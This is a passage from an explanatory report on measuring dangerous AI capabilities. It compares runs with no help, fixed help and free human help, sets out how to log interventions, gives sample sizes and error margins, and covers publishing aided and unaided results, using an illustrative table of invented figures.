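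OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors who will work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules on conflicts of interest, publication and talking to employees. They will evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. Checking the 46 per cent would also require permission to draw a few hundred of October's tasks at random and count how many a person had intervened in.

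### Runs with no help, fixed help and free help

An evaluator can avoid arguments about whether a particular hint mattered by testing the same model with three levels of help. The scaffold, tasks, time limit and number of attempts stay the same, and graders score the results without knowing which level of help produced them.

1. **No help.** The model works in a sealed run.
2. **Fixed help.** The evaluator writes the help before the runs begin and releases it by rule. For example, the model may receive an approval whenever it asks for one, and the message "check your last step" after three failed attempts. No one may adapt these messages to the task.
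3. **Free help.** A person may advise, correct or take over at any time, up to a limit of, say, two hours per task.

The helpers in the free condition should resemble the people named in the threshold, such as novices if it concerns novices or skilled professionals if it concerns well-funded groups. They should work on harmless stand-in tasks. Each condition needs new people or new tasks, because someone who has already watched the model solve a problem can steer it to the answer. If the threshold concerns how much the model helps, another group must attempt the tasks without the model.

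For each intervention, the log should give the time, the helper's background, what the helper could see, exactly what the helper did and how many minutes it took. The evaluator should also save the state of the system just before the intervention. The evaluator can then restart the model from that point 20 times without help. If it recovers in 15 of the 20 runs, the helper probably saved it some time. If it never recovers, the helper supplied something the model lacked.

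The pattern across the conditions is more informative than any single rate, as some invented results show:

| No help | Fixed help | Free help | People without the model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 72% | 74% | 10% | Routine prompting is enough, so almost anybody could supply the help |
| 35% | 37% | 74% | 10% | The helpers' judgement makes the difference, so the result depends on who they are |
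| 5% | 5% | 74% | 72% | The helpers did the work and the model added little |

All three models succeeded 74 per cent of the time with free help, so a report that gave only that result would not distinguish them. The unaided result alone would still not separate the first two, although the first is far more dangerous in the hands of an unskilled criminal.

Each of the three conditions needs enough tasks to keep the margin of error small. For an observed rate of 35 per cent, the margin is about nine percentage points in either direction with 100 tasks per condition, and about 21 points with 20 tasks. Skilled help on long tasks is expensive, since 100 two-hour tasks take 200 hours of an expert's time. An evaluator with a small budget could run the first two conditions, which need no person during the run, on every task, and the third, in which a person helps freely, on a random quarter of them.

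The evaluator should publish both the unaided and the aided result, with the number of interventions and the helpers' total time. It should also decide before the test which result will determine whether the model has crossed a threshold. Otherwise a developer could cite the unaided result to avoid new safeguards and the aided result to impress investors. Under California's SB 53, a misleading choice could count as a false statement about catastrophic risk.

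Some logs of human intervention will be too dangerous to release, because they record how a model and a skilled person got past an obstacle. Summary information is rarely dangerous, so a developer can publish how often people intervened, for how long and with what effect, and let an outside evaluator check this against the full logs.
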